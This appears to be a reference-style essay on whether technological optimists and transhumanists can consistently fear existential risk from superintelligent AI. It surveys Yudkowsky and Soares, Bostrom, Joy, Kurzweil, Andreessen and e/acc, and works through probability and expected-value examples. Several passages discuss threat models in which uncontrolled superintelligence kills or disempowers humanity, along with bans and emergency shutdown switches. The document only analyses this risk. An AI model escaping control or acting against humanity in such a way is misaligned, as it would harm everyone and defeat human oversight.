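# Can a technological optimist or transhumanist take existential risk from AI seriously?

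## What technological optimism, transhumanism and existential risk mean

Many of the people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity are enthusiastic about most other technologies. The same person may campaign for nuclear reactors, settlements on Mars and much longer human lives, but also for a halt to superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some critics conclude that such people are enemies of technology, while others complain that they are so devoted to it that they would let it remake or replace the human species.

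Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are clear examples of technological optimists who take existential risk from AI seriously. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states what they expect from superintelligence. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the book's website, they call themselves more "gung-ho" than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. PauseAI, a group that lobbies and protests for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, says in its *FAQ* that most of its volunteers "consider themselves techno-optimists".

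These are self-descriptions by people with a reason to rebut the charge of technophobia, and PauseAI cites no survey of its members. But the combination also appears among people who build AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and also calls for slower improvement of AI models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that two other chief executives responded favourably, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which plans to settle Mars.

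### Technological optimism

Whether any of these people contradict themselves depends on what an optimist has to believe. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher (2022) defines the view as a stance on which technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. He rejects a looser definition, on which an optimist need only think that technology makes things better than they would otherwise be, because an improved world can still be bad. In his counterexample, a bad world stays the same except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, which is an improvement but gives little reason for optimism. He uses "technology" to mean everything a society invents and produces, since optimism about one gadget would be a much less interesting view.

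Optimists can differ over how far the good outweighs the bad, how certain this is, and how much of it is due to technology. Danaher combines these differences into three sample positions and acknowledges that people may mix them.

| Form of optimism | Margin of good over bad | Confidence | Role of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Long | Certain or necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | Moderate | More probable than not | Important |
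| Weak | Slight | Possible | Important, but neither decisive nor sufficient |

Strong optimism rules out serious concern about AI, because nobody can be certain that the good will prevail while also thinking that a machine might well kill everyone. Moderate optimism is compatible with such concern. In the figures that PauseAI quotes, AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligence, such as human extinction, at 14% on average, with a median of 5%. Researchers who specialise in AI safety average 30%. PauseAI points out that people self-select into both groups, so neither number deserves much weight as a forecast, but they illustrate what serious concern can look like as a degree of belief. Even someone at 30% can still think it more probable than not that things will go well.

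Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use that arithmetic, because they think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Their optimism depends on humanity not wiping itself out. *Are you just pessimistic?* describes the future as likely to be wonderful in that case, and expresses hope that humanity can "hit the brakes".

A person may also think that the good prevails today but fear for the future. Danaher observes that several writers who celebrate the progress of the last few centuries also think it fragile, and that an awareness of existential threats can make such optimists rather conservative, in that they want to keep what they have. Transhumanists are often the opposite, gloomy about a present in which everyone ages and dies but very hopeful about the future.

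How broadly optimists generalise about technology matters as much as how hopeful they are. The claim that every technology is good on balance contradicts the belief that superintelligence would be bad on balance, but the claim that technology is usually good does not. Someone who holds the weaker claim can consistently regard reactors, vaccines and rockets as good on balance and superintelligence as an exception.

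But if one invention in a thousand kills everyone, the good does not prevail, however beneficial the other 999 are. The claim that technology is usually good is therefore not enough to support optimism about technology as a whole, and an optimist who believes in a deadly exception needs some reason to expect that people will handle it. Danaher, who thinks strong optimism is indefensible, defends a modest version based on human agency that may supply such a reason. On this version, it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, whether it does depends on collective effort, and believing in that effort makes success more likely. He adds that inventions alone are never enough, because a society also needs institutions that select which ideas to turn into real things. An optimist of this kind can treat delaying or refusing a technology as part of the collective effort,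 whereas one who thinks that technology develops by its own momentum and will save humanity regardless cannot.

Modest optimism achieves this compatibility easily, since quite a few pessimists would accept that the good might possibly prevail by a slight margin. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) tries to hold a bolder optimism. Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, came to doubt the wisdom of that work and considered taking his own book on neural networks offline. He hopes for a future in which many kinds of posthuman minds live alongside human beings. He also thinks the risk of catastrophe is considerable, and rejects the common assumption that optimism requires denying it. He argues that such denial is like a cancer patient deciding to "choose optimism" and ignoring the diagnosis.

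Nielsen's worry is broader than Yudkowsky and Soares's. He expects science in general to uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He fears superintelligence largely because it would speed up the discovery of these recipes. This makes his optimism about technology harder to defend, since he cannot treat AI as the only exception.

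### Transhumanism and superintelligence

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and bounded intelligence. One of its standard texts is *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and published by the World Transhumanist Association. It defines transhumanism as a movement whose members hold that "fundamentally improving the human condition" through reason is both possible and desirable, especially through widely available technologies that end ageing and enhance human capacities. The definition also includes the study of the promises and potential dangers of those technologies. Bostrom writes that a badly designed superintelligence could cause human extinction, and that transhumanists recognise a moral duty to promote efforts against such risks. The movement's Transhumanist Declaration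 contains similar warnings.

In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More quotes his older definition, from 1990, in which transhumanists seek the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form, guided by life-promoting values. His definition concerns intelligent life rather than the human condition, which is the subject of Bostrom's. For most purposes this difference doesn't matter, but it can with AI, because a machine might advance intelligent life without benefiting any human being.

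The word "posthuman" has the same ambiguity. Bostrom uses it for a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer clearly human. It could be a person after a long series of biological and technical improvements, an "upload" (a mind transferred from a brain to a computer), or an entirely artificial intelligence. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared, and Bostrom wants a society that respects the choice to remain unenhanced.

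The FAQ defines superintelligence as any intellect that can "radically outperform the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom distinguishes a weak kind, a human mind running perhaps a thousand times faster than normal, from a strong kind that is also smarter in quality. Speeding up a dog's brain, for example, would not make it equivalent to a human one. Under the FAQ's definition a person might become superintelligent, and Bostrom reports that many transhumanists would like to. Campaigners against superintelligence are concerned with machines, and their proposals need not prevent people from enhancing their own brains, although lawmakers would find it hard to decide how to treat an upload running at high speed.

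### Existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to any risk that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or forever deprive it of most of what it could achieve. The damage must be permanent. A conventional world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but Bostrom classes both as endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

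The definition covers more than extinction. In the FAQ, Bostrom describes a superintelligence that serves one person or a small group. Most people might survive in that world, but it would still count as an existential catastrophe because a great part of humanity's potential would be permanently lost. Permanent stagnation would qualify for the same reason, so a transhumanist who accepts the definition has reason to fear both reckless AI development and an excessive reaction to it.

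The definition also concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, not the present human species as such. If every human gradually and willingly became posthuman, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but no existential catastrophe would have occurred. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves gives another reason not to equate existential catastrophe with the end of the species. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. Most people who write about AI use a more familiar definition of existential risk, as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Under both definitions, a machine that killed everyone and left nothing of value behind would be an existential catastrophe, but the definitions can differ on whether a machine that replaced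 humanity and flourished would be one. People still disagree about whether posthumans would count as human survival.

### Three questions of compatibility

"Can an optimist take AI risk seriously?" runs together three questions, and a person may pass on one and fail on another.

One question is whether the beliefs are consistent. By the definitions above they are, unless the optimist is certain of a good outcome or thinks that no technology can be bad on balance. Few critics would be satisfied by consistency alone.

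Remedies for AI risk could still defeat the optimist's other aims. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stopping AI "really would be like halting technology itself". Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise economic growth at least tenfold. AI would then drive nearly all later innovation, so stopping it would resemble a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have held back most of the inventions that came after. On this argument, a person who wants cures and Mars settlements would give up most of them for safety, although holding both concerns is not shown to be contradictory. How much they would lose depends on which AI is restricted. PauseAI would leave almost all existing AI legal, so the loss is the progress that only more powerful general systems could deliver. If those systems can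 substitute for human labour, as in the growth models, that loss is still very large.

Optimists may also differ in their underlying values. Danaher makes values a separate step in any argument for optimism, because facts support no verdict until someone adds criteria for what counts as good. Two people may accept the same 14% chance of catastrophe and disagree about what they want to protect. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for someone who thinks first of people now alive, each year of delay means preventable deaths. Another person may care mainly that intelligent life has a long future, and consider a delay of a few decades minor. A third may want that future to belong to humans and find no consolation in brilliant machines. All three can call themselves optimists, and more data about AI would not resolve their disagreement.

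### What serious concern can demand

Taking the risk seriously is also harder for an optimist when it means supporting stronger measures. Almost any optimist can support safety research, which requires very little of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates his involvement in such work to 2016. He has since come to support stronger measures. In 2025 his company supported laws requiring AI developers to be more open about risk. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory technical testing of the most advanced models. In September he asked for a slower pace, partly because AI had begun to advance much faster that summer, though he expected that progress would "still seem fast". His November proposals for legislation include government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger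 model helps to build the next. A delay of that length would barely affect the hope of curing most diseases within a decade.

A ban is a stronger demand, and proposed bans differ in when they would be lifted. PauseAI wants an international treaty against more powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them provably safe and the systems are under democratic control. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think humanity could build superintelligence safely one day, "with a lot more time". An optimist can regard these demands as a postponement, although a condition as strict as provable safety might take a very long time to meet.

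Politicians in Britain and the United States took up proposals to ban superintelligence in September 2026. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A permanent ban is difficult for a transhumanist to accept because, if safe superintelligence is possible and much of what intelligent life could achieve depends on it, a ban that nobody could ever lift would itself curtail that potential. A transhumanist might still vote for the bill, because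 a later legislature could repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for an end to research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because he thought some future uses were too dangerous. In the FAQ Bostrom sides with Joy's critics, who thought a worldwide ban was unrealistic and feared it would also delay protective inventions. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology are among the main means by which transhumanists hope to end disease and ageing, so a transhumanist who accepted Joy's proposal would have to give up most of the transhumanist programme.

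## The view that each technology should be judged on its own

People who want nuclear reactors and much longer lives, but not superintelligence, need a reason to treat superintelligence differently. One answer is that an opinion about technology in general is little help in judging a particular technology. A doctor can prescribe hundreds of drugs and refuse to give thalidomide to pregnant women without seeming hostile to medicine. If technologies differ from one another as much as drugs do, an enthusiast can think AI is dangerous without changing their view of other technologies.

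### "Technology" as a category

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made this argument in 2023. Elmore accuses both supporters and opponents of technology of a "bucket error", a term Anna Salamon coined for treating separate ideas as one. In Salamon's example, a girl who wants to be a writer denies that she has misspelled a word, because she assumes that writers can spell. Similarly, to someone who puts all technology in one bucket, admitting that AI is dangerous would feel like admitting that the opponents of railways and vaccines were right, although the two claims are unrelated.

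Elmore's examples of technology include controlled fire, ploughs, personal computers, butterfly hair clips and computer viruses. All of them apply knowledge, and most let people do more, but she sees no useful trend in whether technologies turn out well. She accepts that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm so far, but denies that anyone can use this record to forecast the effects of AI.

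A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate a new one, and Elmore wants a much narrower class for AI than "technology". One could just as accurately call AI a weapon or, once it matches human abilities, an "alien mind", and each label leads to a different forecast. She adds that enthusiasts tend to forget weapons when they list technology's successes. Governments have restricted nuclear and chemical weapons, and she doubts that this has held the world back.

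The choice of class can change a forecast enormously. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will be a disaster as (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *d* is the number of disasters in *n* past cases. No technology has yet killed everyone, so *d* is zero. Counting 98 major inventions gives 1/100, or 1%. Counting minor inventions too, for a total of 100,000, gives about 0.001%. Counting only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons gives 1/5, or 20%. None of these is a serious estimate, but the highest is about 20,000 times the lowest, even though all three use the same formula and a record with no disasters.

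Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because anyone looking back would find that humanity had survived, however dangerous its inventions had been. When people tell Elmore that the world has never ended before, she replies that it has ended for most species, and that nobody would be here to look back on human extinction if it had already happened. The record is still some evidence, because if inventions often came close to killing everyone, history should contain many disasters that killed half of humanity and left survivors to record them.

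Matthew Yglesias, an American journalist, attacks the same habit of thought in his newsletter, Slow Boring, and calls it the "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy". People correctly observe that technological progress has improved human life more than almost anything else, then infer that every instance of progress is good. Yglesias abandoned several drafts because he doubted that anyone believed this. He changed his mind when the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Yglesias reads the manifesto as an attempt to use general enthusiasm for progress to avoid arguing about the specific risks of AI.

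Yglesias's counterexamples are mostly ordinary. Producers have become much better at making and distributing fentanyl over the past decade, with terrible results. Cigarettes were a bad invention, even though drying herbs and making matches were good ones. Yglesias is angry at the activists of the 1970s who made nuclear reactors uneconomical, but he still thinks some nuclear regulation is needed, and he is glad that Walmart doesn't sell tactical nuclear weapons. He compares the arrival of superintelligence to that of aliens with advanced technology, which would excite and frighten any sensible person. He also notes that ships able to cross the ocean were very bad for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

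Fentanyl and cigarettes are counterexamples to the claim that all technology is good, but societies survive them, so they are no reason to expect a catastrophe from AI. The ships are a closer comparison because they nearly destroyed some peoples, but they show only that a technology can do this.

One of Yglesias's readers objected that techno-optimists don't hold the view he attacks, and instead think that activists and officials are not competent to decide which kinds of progress to allow. This is a much better position than the fallacy, since no list of harmful inventions can refute it. Even if fentanyl is terrible, governments may still ban the wrong things. But a view about who should decide implies nothing about how dangerous AI is. Someone could accept this view and also believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They would then have to choose between a clumsy regulator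 and none.

### A rule of thumb that evidence can override

In the discussion that followed Elmore's argument, one commenter agreed with most of it but defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb. The commenter compared it to the rule that lying is bad. Lying is sometimes right, but the rule is useful because it makes people look for strong evidence before deciding they have found an exception. The commenter also thought that most people are too pessimistic about new technologies, while happily using whatever was new ten years ago, and suspected that the same bias affects opinions about AI.

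Another commenter argued that a broad class was the best anyone could use, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, did not yet exist to be tested. Narrow classes such as self-replicating bioweapons contain very few cases, and anyone who puts AI in one of them is guessing. This is a difficulty with Elmore's proposal, but forecasters can start from the broad class and then adjust for what they learn about the particular technology.

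Suppose that 1% of new technologies are catastrophic, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of the catastrophic ones and 4% of the others. Among 10,000 new technologies, the warning sign would appear in 80 of the 100 catastrophic ones and 396 of the 9,900 others. So 80 of the 476 technologies with the warning sign would be catastrophic, or about 17%. The calculation is shorter with odds. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the warning sign multiplies them by 20 because it is 20 times as likely to appear in a catastrophic technology. This gives odds of 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

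An enthusiast can therefore begin with a very favourable view of technology, change nothing in that view, and still end up seriously worried about one invention. How worried depends on both the starting point and the strength of the evidence:

| Starting chance of catastrophe | Evidence 2 times likelier if catastrophic | 20 times likelier | 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
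| 1% | 2% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 69% | 92% |

Two people can both reason correctly and still disagree by a factor of hundreds. A confident prediction of doom requires either a high starting probability or very strong evidence. Several arguments may together provide such evidence, but one can multiply their effects only if they are independent, and arguments for AI risk often share assumptions.

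The commenter's point about pessimism also fits into this calculation. If people raise the alarm about 90% of catastrophic technologies and 45% of harmless ones, an alarm is only twice as likely when the danger is real, so it raises the estimate from 1% to 2%. Widespread fear of AI therefore deserves little weight as evidence. That is a poor reason to dismiss a laboratory result or a detailed account of how an AI could escape control, although a pessimist may overrate that evidence too.

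### How a technology can be probably good and too risky

Several people in the same discussion believed both that AI would probably turn out well and that its risks were too high, although these beliefs sound incompatible. One put the chance that AI would turn out well at more than 80% and called the remaining risk unacceptably high. Another suggested that someone who sees a 90% chance of an abundant world and a 10% chance of catastrophe could reasonably say that AI follows the general trend of technology being good, and also that 10% is far too high with such high stakes and so much difficulty in changing course later.

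Calling a technology "probably good" means that a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but whether a risk is acceptable also depends on how much people stand to gain or lose. A plane that crashes on one flight in ten will probably arrive safely, but passengers should still refuse to board it.

Suppose that success is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −*L*, and never building the technology is worth 0. With the 17% chance of catastrophe from the example above, building it has an expected value of 0.83 − 0.17*L*, which is negative if *L* is more than about 4.9. So a person who thinks catastrophe would be over five times as bad as success would be good should decide against building the technology, even though they think it would probably succeed.

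A person who would accept the gamble may still have reason to wait. If *L* is 4, building at once has an expected value of 0.15. Suppose that a delay cuts the risk from 17% to 5% but loses a tenth of the benefits, because some people die before they can enjoy them. The expected value rises to 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.655. This result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting makes the technology much safer. If the risk stayed at 17%, waiting would only lose a tenth of the benefits.

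The commenter who defended the rule of thumb supported safety research and careful regulation, and thought the existential risk from AI was "way too high". They objected only to calling AI an exception to the rule that technology is good, because in the most likely scenario it might be the best technology ever. Much of this disagreement with Elmore is about words, since AI could be like other technology in that it will probably turn out well and still be unusual in that people should not simply go ahead with it.

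### Enthusiasts who warned about their own technologies

The position "I love technology, but not this one" is older than the argument about AI, although critics sometimes suspect it was invented for that argument. In 1986 Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* popularised the idea of nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build products atom by atom. The book has chapters on abundance, space, healing and long life, followed by a chapter on the dangers called "Engines of Destruction". The most famous of these dangers was "grey goo", a runaway mass of self-copying machines. Drexler did not ask anyone to stop. According to Foresight International's review of the book, *Engines of Creation, Doubleday, New York, 1986*, he argued that competition makes it impossible to slow the pace of change, and that a faster pace makes a fatal error more likely. He concluded that society should get better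 at foresight so that it can steer technology in safer directions.

Drexler later revised his warning. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that he published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. By then, fear of grey goo had hampered public debate about nanotechnology for years. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought that advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. He said people had called him both a proponent and an opponent of the field. His case is a good example of judging a technology on its details, but it should also make other enthusiasts careful, because the fear persisted after the details changed.

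*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) set out the movement's founding principles, which several authors and organisations later revised. In the version that the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009, the third clause recognises "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies", describes scenarios in which humanity loses most or all of what it values, and ends by stating that "not all change is progress". Other clauses call for heavy funding to reduce existential risks and for a social order in which people can carry out responsible decisions. These clauses contradict the idea that a transhumanist must welcome every invention. But the Declaration lists reducing existential risks and preserving life as urgent priorities without ranking them, so it is little help to a transhumanist who thinks that faster AI would advance one at the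 expense of the other.

Two years after the first draft of the Declaration, Bill Joy proposed giving up research in whole fields. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote "I am not a Luddite." He had spent his career building computers and software, and he credited the Industrial Revolution with improving everyone's life. His alarm began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become nearly immortal by merging with machines.

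Joy singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because a robot, an engineered organism or a nanomachine could copy itself, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas he expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, so that small groups could use them for mass destruction. He considered defences, including Drexler's proposed shield against dangerous replicators, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but feared that it would attack the biosphere itself. He concluded that the only realistic option was "relinquishment", limiting dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that verification would be harder for technologies with so many commercial uses.

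Kurzweil's optimism had alarmed Joy, but Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's concerns about self-replication. He often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. Joy quotes Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which means the chance of disaster could be nearly even. Kurzweil said they disagreed about "the granularity of relinquishment", meaning how broad a range of technology people should give up.

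Kurzweil thought that nanotechnology was too broad a field to relinquish as a whole. It results from a trend towards smaller components throughout industry, and many separate projects contribute to it. He thought a ban would drive the work underground, leaving it to less responsible people such as terrorists, and would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to build physical devices that could replicate in a natural environment. Another design would make each device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so that it could not replicate by itself.

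Max More took a harsher line in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a May 2000 reply to Joy. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a dystopia. But he acknowledged that Kurzweil's narrower version could reduce some of the dangers.

The exchange shows that judging each technology on its own is difficult, because somebody has to decide what counts as one technology. Joy judged whole fields, while Kurzweil judged designs within a field. Kurzweil quoted a passage from Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. Kaczynski argued that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and much else, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but thought the benefits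 were much larger.

The mathematician John von Neumann made a related point in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes at length. He wrote that the techniques that help people are closely mixed with the ones that hurt them, and that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". If this is true of whole fields, people will often be unable to act on a separate verdict about each one. Von Neumann still thought that safety could come only from a long series of small, correct decisions, which is a kind of case-by-case judgement rather than a verdict on technology as a whole.

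Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks made the tradition more systematic, and listed the misuse of nanotechnology alongside badly designed superintelligence. He has since written that transhumanism does not entail technological optimism, and that avoiding existential catastrophe is the most fundamental requirement of the transhumanist project. Nobody can become posthuman if humanity has died out, so on his account concern about risk follows from transhumanist hopes.

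### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned against the technology he had set out to build. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he was captivated by the progress a superhuman mind could bring, until he realised that such a mind might be very hard to control and possibly deadly. He then turned to making AI safe. For years MIRI's mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact", which still assumed that somebody would build it. By 2024 its objective had changed to persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

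*The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025) also describes a dramatic change of mind, but attributes Yudkowsky's present view partly to a very human obsession with death. Whatever his motive, simple technophobia is an unlikely explanation, because he was once as enthusiastic about superintelligence as anyone and changed his mind for reasons to do with superintelligence itself.

A person who has changed his mind may still be a poor forecaster. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari groups this with other failed predictions of catastrophe, but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. In the calculation above, the failed prediction is a reason to give Yudkowsky's alarm less weight, but it has much less bearing on evidence that other people can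 check.

### Supporting technology while demanding a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls for a global ban on advanced AI development. On the book's website, they propose limiting how many advanced AI chips a private person may own and banning research, because further breakthroughs might make superintelligence impossible to prevent. These demands go much further than Kurzweil's guidelines. Yet they answer "No" in *Are you anti-technology?*, and they publicly support nuclear power, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

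Yudkowsky and Soares also hold, as a general principle, that when an invention endangers only customers who understand and accept the risks, the decision belongs to those customers. Some transhumanists would apply the same principle to enhancing their own bodies. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and approve of some technologies that harm people who never agreed to the risk. They think the world was better off once industrialisation was complete, even though London burned coal to industrialise and the smoke gave many people lung cancer.

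The coal example shows how much harm they will tolerate. They accept thousands of deaths from lung cancer in exchange for the benefits of industry, so they don't require a technology to be harmless. They object to superintelligence, which they call "a very unusual case", on the grounds that it would kill everyone, leaving nobody to enjoy the benefits. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they address "fellow technophiles" who distrust any hostility to progress, and argue that a rush to superintelligence would ruin their shared hopes.

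Critics can accept that Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere and still think the ban fits poorly with their general outlook. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that a complete research ban would stop a general-purpose technology that already improves health and productivity, and that enforcing it would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. This repeats Kurzweil's complaint about granularity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, that some AI work could continue, and that how much depends on how well inspectors can verify that nobody is doing dangerous work. They also suggest emergency switches in AI chips and data centres, like the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor.

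### The case that AI is an exception

Judging each technology on its own makes it consistent to fear AI and welcome the rest, but this is not evidence that AI is dangerous. By the same reasoning, an enthusiast could consistently oppose vaccines, nuclear reactors or any other single technology and still be wrong about it.

Consistency also requires applying the same standard of evidence to each technology. Many enthusiasts reject frightening predictions about nuclear power because opponents exaggerated the dangers of reactors and their waste. If they accept frightening predictions about AI on no better evidence, they are judging the two technologies by different standards, even though their beliefs don't contradict each other. To avoid this, they need stronger evidence about AI than the opponents of reactors had about nuclear power.

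Reviewers disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether such evidence exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who have an interest in the answer because their company aims to automate human labour, complain that the book contains much less evidence than its title suggests. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that the book leaves some of its premises unexplained. The review in Lawfare sets out the premises for one part of the case, the forecast that somebody will build superintelligence: AI executives plan to build it and have strong financial reasons to succeed, AI systems may automate AI research, and no law of physics forbids a machine mind superior to a human one. These are claims about AI and the companies that develop it, so a person's general attitude to technology does not help to check them.

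People who agree about the value of technology can also disagree about a particular technology. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025) presents a 2025 debate between Yudkowsky and Mark Miller, a senior fellow of the institute that Drexler founded. The two men have similar hopes for the long-term future but reached opposite conclusions about superintelligence.

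## The charge that people who warn about AI are against technology

Yudkowsky and Miller argued about superintelligence itself, but other critics suspect the people who fear it of being hostile to technology in general, even when those people say they support nuclear power and spaceflight. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, made the best-known version of this accusation. The investor Peter Thiel, the presidential adviser David Sacks, and the founders of effective accelerationism have made others, and each version depends on different facts.

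### Andreessen's essays

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) described the public alarm about AI as a moral panic. He thinks some people have believed that each important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, would destroy society. He concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic can start from a legitimate concern, but he argues that panic inflates the concern until people can no longer deal sensibly with the real problems.

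He then borrows an idea from economics, "Baptists and bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, many devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining the country, while bootleggers made fortunes selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. He expects the bootleggers to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which supporters promoted as a way to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks are now much larger.

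Andreessen also doubts the sincerity of some of the Baptists. He suspects that AI developers who agonise over their work are boasting about its importance, as John von Neumann said of Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb. He describes AI safety researchers as "paid to be doomers", and compares the movement to religious sects that expect the end of the world.

Andreessen accepts that attacking motives is not enough, so he also argues that an AI is mathematics and code, and therefore has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Alan Jacobs, who wrote a critical commentary on the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but thinks Andreessen mostly calls people names instead of answering the question. The toaster argument is also weak. A chess program isn't alive, yet it reliably steers the game towards checkmate even when its opponent is trying to prevent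 it. An AI system's safety depends on what it steers towards, whether or not it is alive.

Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) extended the attack well beyond AI. He claims that society has suffered a six-decade campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". "Existential risk" comes first in his list of the campaign's names, which also includes sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the limits of growth. He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but he attributes these ideas to *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

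His main example of the harm such ideas can do is nuclear power. He argues that people invented the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that an innovation should not be used until it is known to be safe, to prevent the spread of reactors. He wants to build the thousand American reactors that President Nixon called for in 1973. On AI he goes further and writes that preventable deaths caused by slowing it down are "a form of murder".

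### The founders of effective accelerationism

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the public launch of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 post by "Beff Jezos". This was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a computing company. In *Ep 76* of his podcast, Lonsdale introduces e/acc as a "counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". Degrowth is the view that rich economies should shrink, so Lonsdale is grouping people who want less technology with people who fear one kind of it.

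In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the theory behind e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy and disperse it. They regard life, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process, and want people to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding it up. One reader replied with the case of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should nourish younger creatures. The reply is a good one, because a tendency in nature does not determine what people should value.

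Beff Jezos and bayeslord's argument against regulation does not depend on the physics. It relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 1% a year and half by 3%. The average growth rate starts at 2% and rises as the faster firms come to dominate. If every firm had to follow the same plan and grew by 2%, the average would stay at 2%. They argue that heavy regulation reduces variation in this way and so slows progress.

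This is a sensible reason to prefer experiments to central plans, but it holds only if failures are survivable. Competition improves an industry because bad firms go bankrupt and the others carry on. If one firm's mistake could kill everyone, more variation among firms would also mean more chances of such a mistake.

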